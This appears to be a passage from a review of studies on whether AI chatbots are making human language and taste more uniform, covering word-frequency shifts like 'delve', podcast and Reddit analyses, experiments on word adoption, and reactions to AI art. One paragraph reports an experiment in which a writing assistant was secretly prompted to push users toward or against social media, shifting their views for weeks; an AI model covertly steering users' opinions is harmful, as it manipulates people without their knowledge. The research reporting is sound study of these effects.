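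The results vary between languages, which is a reason for caution. The news collection doesn't record which outlet each sentence came from, so a change in the mix of outlets could produce a rise or a fall. The result also depends on how many words one counts, since the top 50 rose by 9.9% on average. In the ten languages with data back to 2012, some of the words were already rising slowly before ChatGPT and then rose faster. Juzek suggests that AI may be amplifying existing tendencies.

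These findings could reflect people publishing AI-written text, adopting AI-typical wording themselves, or both, because readers can't tell from a printed "emphasize" whether a person or an AI chose it. Juzek also conjectures that people who keep meeting AI-typical wording may find it more familiar and easier to process, and therefore more acceptable. The study doesn't test this, and Juzek acknowledges that it doesn't show that languages are becoming more alike overall.

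### A Reddit result that disappeared

In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, Liu (2026) withdrew the finding that conservative Reddit users began to write more alike after ChatGPT's release, and redid the whole analysis with comment length held fixed.

The shift among those users shrank from 0.96 to 0.13 standard deviations, and the margin of error included zero. Liu also tried more than two thousand other dates in place of ChatGPT's release. The difference between conservative and progressive users at the actual release date was larger than at about 60% of those dates, so it was not unusual.

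The reanalysis also followed individual authors. If people were posting AI text or absorbing its style, each person's comments should have moved closer to the average comment in their group. In three of the four groups, the comments moved very slightly further away, and in the fourth they hardly moved. This is evidence that neither behaviour had much effect in these two forums.

A smaller effect may still exist. The test for conservative users could reliably detect only shifts of about half a standard deviation or more, and the comparison between the two camps could detect only a huge one. When Liu used data starting in 2021 instead of 2019, both camps in the conservative forum did become more alike after ChatGPT's release, though only the left-wing users' shift remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

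Left-wing and right-wing comments in r/AskConservatives converged before ChatGPT came out. The distance between the average left-wing comment and the average right-wing one fell by 88% between 2019 and 2022, then stayed flat. Liu doesn't know why. Anyone who compared only 2019 with 2023 could have wrongly credited ChatGPT with the change.

### Words in unscripted speech

People can't paste ChatGPT's words into a conversation, so speech is a better place than writing to look for whether people have adopted its vocabulary. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) collected 1,326 episodes of 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. The sample contained 22.1 million words, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. They counted how often 20 words that earlier studies had linked to AI appeared in it.

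Fourteen of the 20 words became more common, five of them significantly. Six became less common, with significant declines for "crucial" and "realm". Combined use of the 20 words rose by about 23%, while use of a set of synonyms rose by about 3%, which wasn't significant.

The individual results rest on small counts. "Surpass" more than doubled, but only from roughly 15 uses in the early episodes to 41 in the later ones. The mix of speakers also changed. Each podcast supplied the same number of episodes to both periods, but Lex Fridman's episodes got longer, and his podcast's share of all the words grew from 21% to 31%. "Align" may have risen for another reason, since it's a technical term for making AI systems do what people intend, which technology podcasts had good reason to discuss after 2022.

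*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses far more data. Its latest version covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose use had followed the same trend before its release. This estimates how common the favoured word would have been without ChatGPT.

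Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than predicted from its control. The estimated increase was about 30% for education and business podcasts and 9% for a general sample, while the word became slightly rarer in sports podcasts. This is roughly the order one would expect if the word spread from early ChatGPT users to other people.

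The effect extended beyond one word. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and eight became less common. Thirteen of the rises and two of the falls were statistically credible. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, they found no such rise in the favoured words.

This is good evidence of adoption, but it has a weakness. The software classified episodes as spontaneous or not from a segment in the middle, while the word counts apparently covered the whole recording. A host who reads out a ChatGPT-written introduction promising to "delve into" the week's topic could therefore add to the count, even if the conversation that follows is unscripted. Some of the measured adoption may be AI-written text read aloud rather than a change in how people speak.

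### After the chatbot is gone

Researchers can show directly that people adopt a chatbot's words by testing whether they still use them without the chatbot. Yakura and colleagues did this with 496 people, who played a guessing game with a chatbot. In each of 12 rounds, the chatbot described a picture and the player had to identify it. For each pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", the researchers randomly chose which one a player's chatbot would use. The players then described the picture aloud.

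After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, the players described nine new pictures with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and its synonym 23% of the time. When they had to choose the better label for a picture, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 players had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

Because participants were randomly assigned, this is strong evidence that people adopt a chatbot's words, at least for a few minutes. The labelling task also comes close to measuring approval, since people preferred the word they had heard. But someone can prefer "mug" without thinking less of people who say "cup". The effect is about as large as Yakura and colleagues say one would expect from talking to another person, so chatbots may differ from human speakers here only in how many people they talk to.

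Whether this makes people more alike depends on whether they are all exposed to the same words. Suppose everyone's chatbot uses "mug", and 58% of people then say "mug" while 23% say "cup". Two random people will choose the same word about 39% of the time, ignoring anyone who uses both. If half the chatbots use "mug" and half use "cup", each word ends up at about 40% and two people match only 33% of the time, even though each person is influenced just as much. "Delve" could spread as it did partly because GPT-3.5 dominated the market for about 18 months. The lists of overused words that Juzek drew from GPT and Gemini correlated only moderately (0.46), so a more divided market should pull people in more directions.

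AI's influence on opinions may last longer than its influence on word choice. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* based on a report in *Nature*, describes work by Mor Naaman of Cornell University. In one experiment, researchers secretly prompted a writing assistant to favour or oppose social media. According to the article, this changed what people wrote and still influenced their views in surveys weeks later. This change in views is closer to approval than anything found in the word counts, but it doesn't show that people's later writing was alike.

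### Taste in pictures and music

The studies of pictures and sound described here measure reactions at one time, so they can show what people think of AI-made work but not whether exposure has changed their taste. Researchers can still count how often "delve" appears in a podcast from 2019, but they can't ask what people in 2019 would have thought of a glossy fantasy portrait.

*Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* (Grassini and Koivisto, 2024) reports a study in which 201 people rated pictures in styles such as cubism and impressionism. Their average liking score was 59.2 for the AI-made pictures and 47.3 for those made by people. They couldn't tell which was which, and were slightly more likely to take the AI pictures for human work. But the more strongly they believed that a picture came from AI, the less they liked it, regardless of its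 actual source.

Grassini and Koivisto call this a negative bias against AI art. But nobody told the participants where the pictures came from, so disliking a picture might also have led people to decide that it was AI-made. Randomly labelling the same picture "AI" for some people and "human" for others would settle the question. The paper cites an earlier study, though, that found a strong bias against AI-made art, especially among people who think of creativity as uniquely human. The preference for the AI pictures may not generalise, and Grassini and Koivisto say that it applies only to the pictures they used.

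Micalizzi's *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions* found similar ambivalence about both images and sound. It combined a representative survey of Italians with tests in which people judged AI-made and human work. People often found the AI work technically competent and convincing, but rarely regarded it as fully creative. They were also getting used to AI in everyday life, and their ethical doubts tended to fade as it became familiar. People could therefore accept generated music as background while cooking without ever admiring it.

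By Juzek's reasoning, a style should become more acceptable as people see more of it. The researcher Bellaiche, quoted in Design Observer (2026), instead expects people to get used to AI images and care less about them. Neither guess comes with data on taste. The Ghibli craze faded within weeks, which suggests that people tire of a style quickly. But many of them moved on to another style from the same tool, so they may have tired of Ghibli but not of AI images.

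Researchers could test these guesses. LAION has kept people's old ratings of AI-generated pictures, so researchers could have similar people rate the same pictures again. A change in the ratings would show that taste had changed, but not why. To test whether exposure is the cause, they could randomly assign some people a feed full of one AI-typical style for a month, then have everyone judge new hand-made pictures. If exposure changes taste, the people who saw that style should favour hand-made pictures that resemble it more than the other group does.

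### When a word gives AI away

Some of the words that spread after ChatGPT's release have since become less common. Geng and Trotta tracked word frequencies in 1.29 million abstracts of scientific papers posted to the preprint site arXiv between 2018 and 2024 (*Human-LLM Coevolution*, 2025). "Delve", "intricate" and "realm" became much more common after ChatGPT's release. In March and April 2024, several papers identified such words as signs of AI writing, and use of the words began to fall in April.

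Other researchers had attributed the fall in the use of "delve" to the release of GPT-4o in May. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline started too early for that, although the new model could have contributed later. They also point out that "significant", another word ChatGPT uses often, kept becoming more common. Few people had read the paper that identified it, and the word is too ordinary to make anyone suspicious.

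The fall in "delve" may show people hiding AI's style more than rejecting it. In a test, Geng and Trotta asked GPT-4o-mini to revise abstracts without using "realm", "pivotal", "intricate" or "showcasing", and the words became rarer but didn't vanish. Authors could give a model the same instruction, or delete the words by hand, and publish text that was otherwise the model's.

The use of "delve" in podcasts peaked around mid-2024, then dropped. In the general sample, it fell to 35% below the level Yakura and colleagues would have expected without ChatGPT, with a margin of error from 7% to 57%. OpenAI's newer models had stopped favouring the word by then, but if people had merely stopped hearing it from ChatGPT, its use should have returned to about its old level. Words that ChatGPT avoids haven't become rarer in speech, so a lack of exposure doesn't explain the shortfall well. Some speakers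 were probably avoiding "delve" because it had come to sound like AI.

"Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than before. Like "significant" in scientific papers, they may have remained common because fewer people recognise them as AI words. If so, complaints about AI's style will mostly remove its best-known features and leave the rest.

Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, looked for a similar rise and fall in overall style. (This is Vivan Doshi, not the Doshi of the short-story experiment.) They trained an old type of language model, GPT-2, on text from before 2022 and compared its predictions with those of a newer model, Llama 3. They scored text as more AI-like the better Llama 3 predicted it relative to GPT-2. In Discord messages, the average score rose 23% by mid-2023, then fell 18% from its peak. In scientific papers, it rose 15% and then fell 12%. These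 changes left both averages about 1% above where they began.

Doshi and Li also sorted 2,100 Discord users by how their style had changed. About 18% had become more AI-like, 21% had kept or increased their distance from AI style, and 41% had changed moderately while writing more about AI. The rest fitted no group. An unchanged average can therefore hide people moving in opposite directions, which would tend to make a community more varied. The measure is rough, though, because a newer model will also be better at predicting new slang, even with Doshi and Li's control for topic. They call the 21% "Resistors", which implies a motive that can't be inferred from message logs.

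Visual artists may be reacting in a similar way. The Pixiv illustrators who moved away from the tags that AI users favoured were also moving away from what generators produce most often, although they may have wanted to avoid competition rather than to make their work look less like AI output.

### Whether culture resists uniformity

According to *Science and Technology Daily*, Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, points out that globalisation has reduced some large-scale measures of variety, such as the number of languages, while new cultures have kept appearing on a small scale. The article also argues that culture is very resilient because people want to be distinctive, especially when they worry that others will mistake their work for a machine's.

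*The Variance Paradox* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for optimism. It argues that AI standardises forms, but that people then carry these forms between fields and combine them in new ways. A standard film-trailer style, for example, might become interesting when someone uses it for a parish newsletter.

Both arguments show that novelty will continue, which few people dispute, but neither shows that it will keep pace with imitation. A new online subculture also doesn't replace a language that has died out.

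The historical argument assumes that AI is like earlier technologies. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) disputes this. It argues that earlier tools mostly helped people store and find information, whereas language models take part in reasoning and writing. If that difference matters as much as the paper suggests, culture's recovery from the printing press or television is weaker evidence of what will happen now. But it is an opinion paper, and the results from Reddit and Discord don't show the steady convergence one might expect from its argument.

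Another reply is that avoiding AI's style can become a norm of its own, and make people more alike in a different way. Suppose writers choose between three verbs, with these invented shares:

| | Delve | Explore | Examine | Two writers choose the same verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 10% | 45% | 45% | 42% |
| ChatGPT's favourite spreads | 40% | 30% | 30% | 34% |
| Everyone avoids it | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

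In this example, the spread of "delve" makes word choice more varied because the word was previously rare. A rise in AI-typical words is therefore evidence of AI's influence but not necessarily of homogenization. The backlash in the example then leaves writers with less variety than they had before ChatGPT, but it could instead add variety if writers replaced "delve" with a wide range of other verbs or rewrote the sentence.

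Some signs suggest that avoiding AI's style is becoming a norm and not just a habit. LinkedIn's button for reporting "AI slop" lets people punish the style, and Yakura and colleagues suggest that listeners may come to associate words like "delve" with low skill or careless use of AI. If they do, the clearest change in norms so far would be a turn against AI's style. It would also affect people who don't use AI, who might have to stop using words they learned long ago. Juzek warns that treating certain words as proof of AI could stigmatise non-native speakers, whose writing AI detectors already tend to misjudge.
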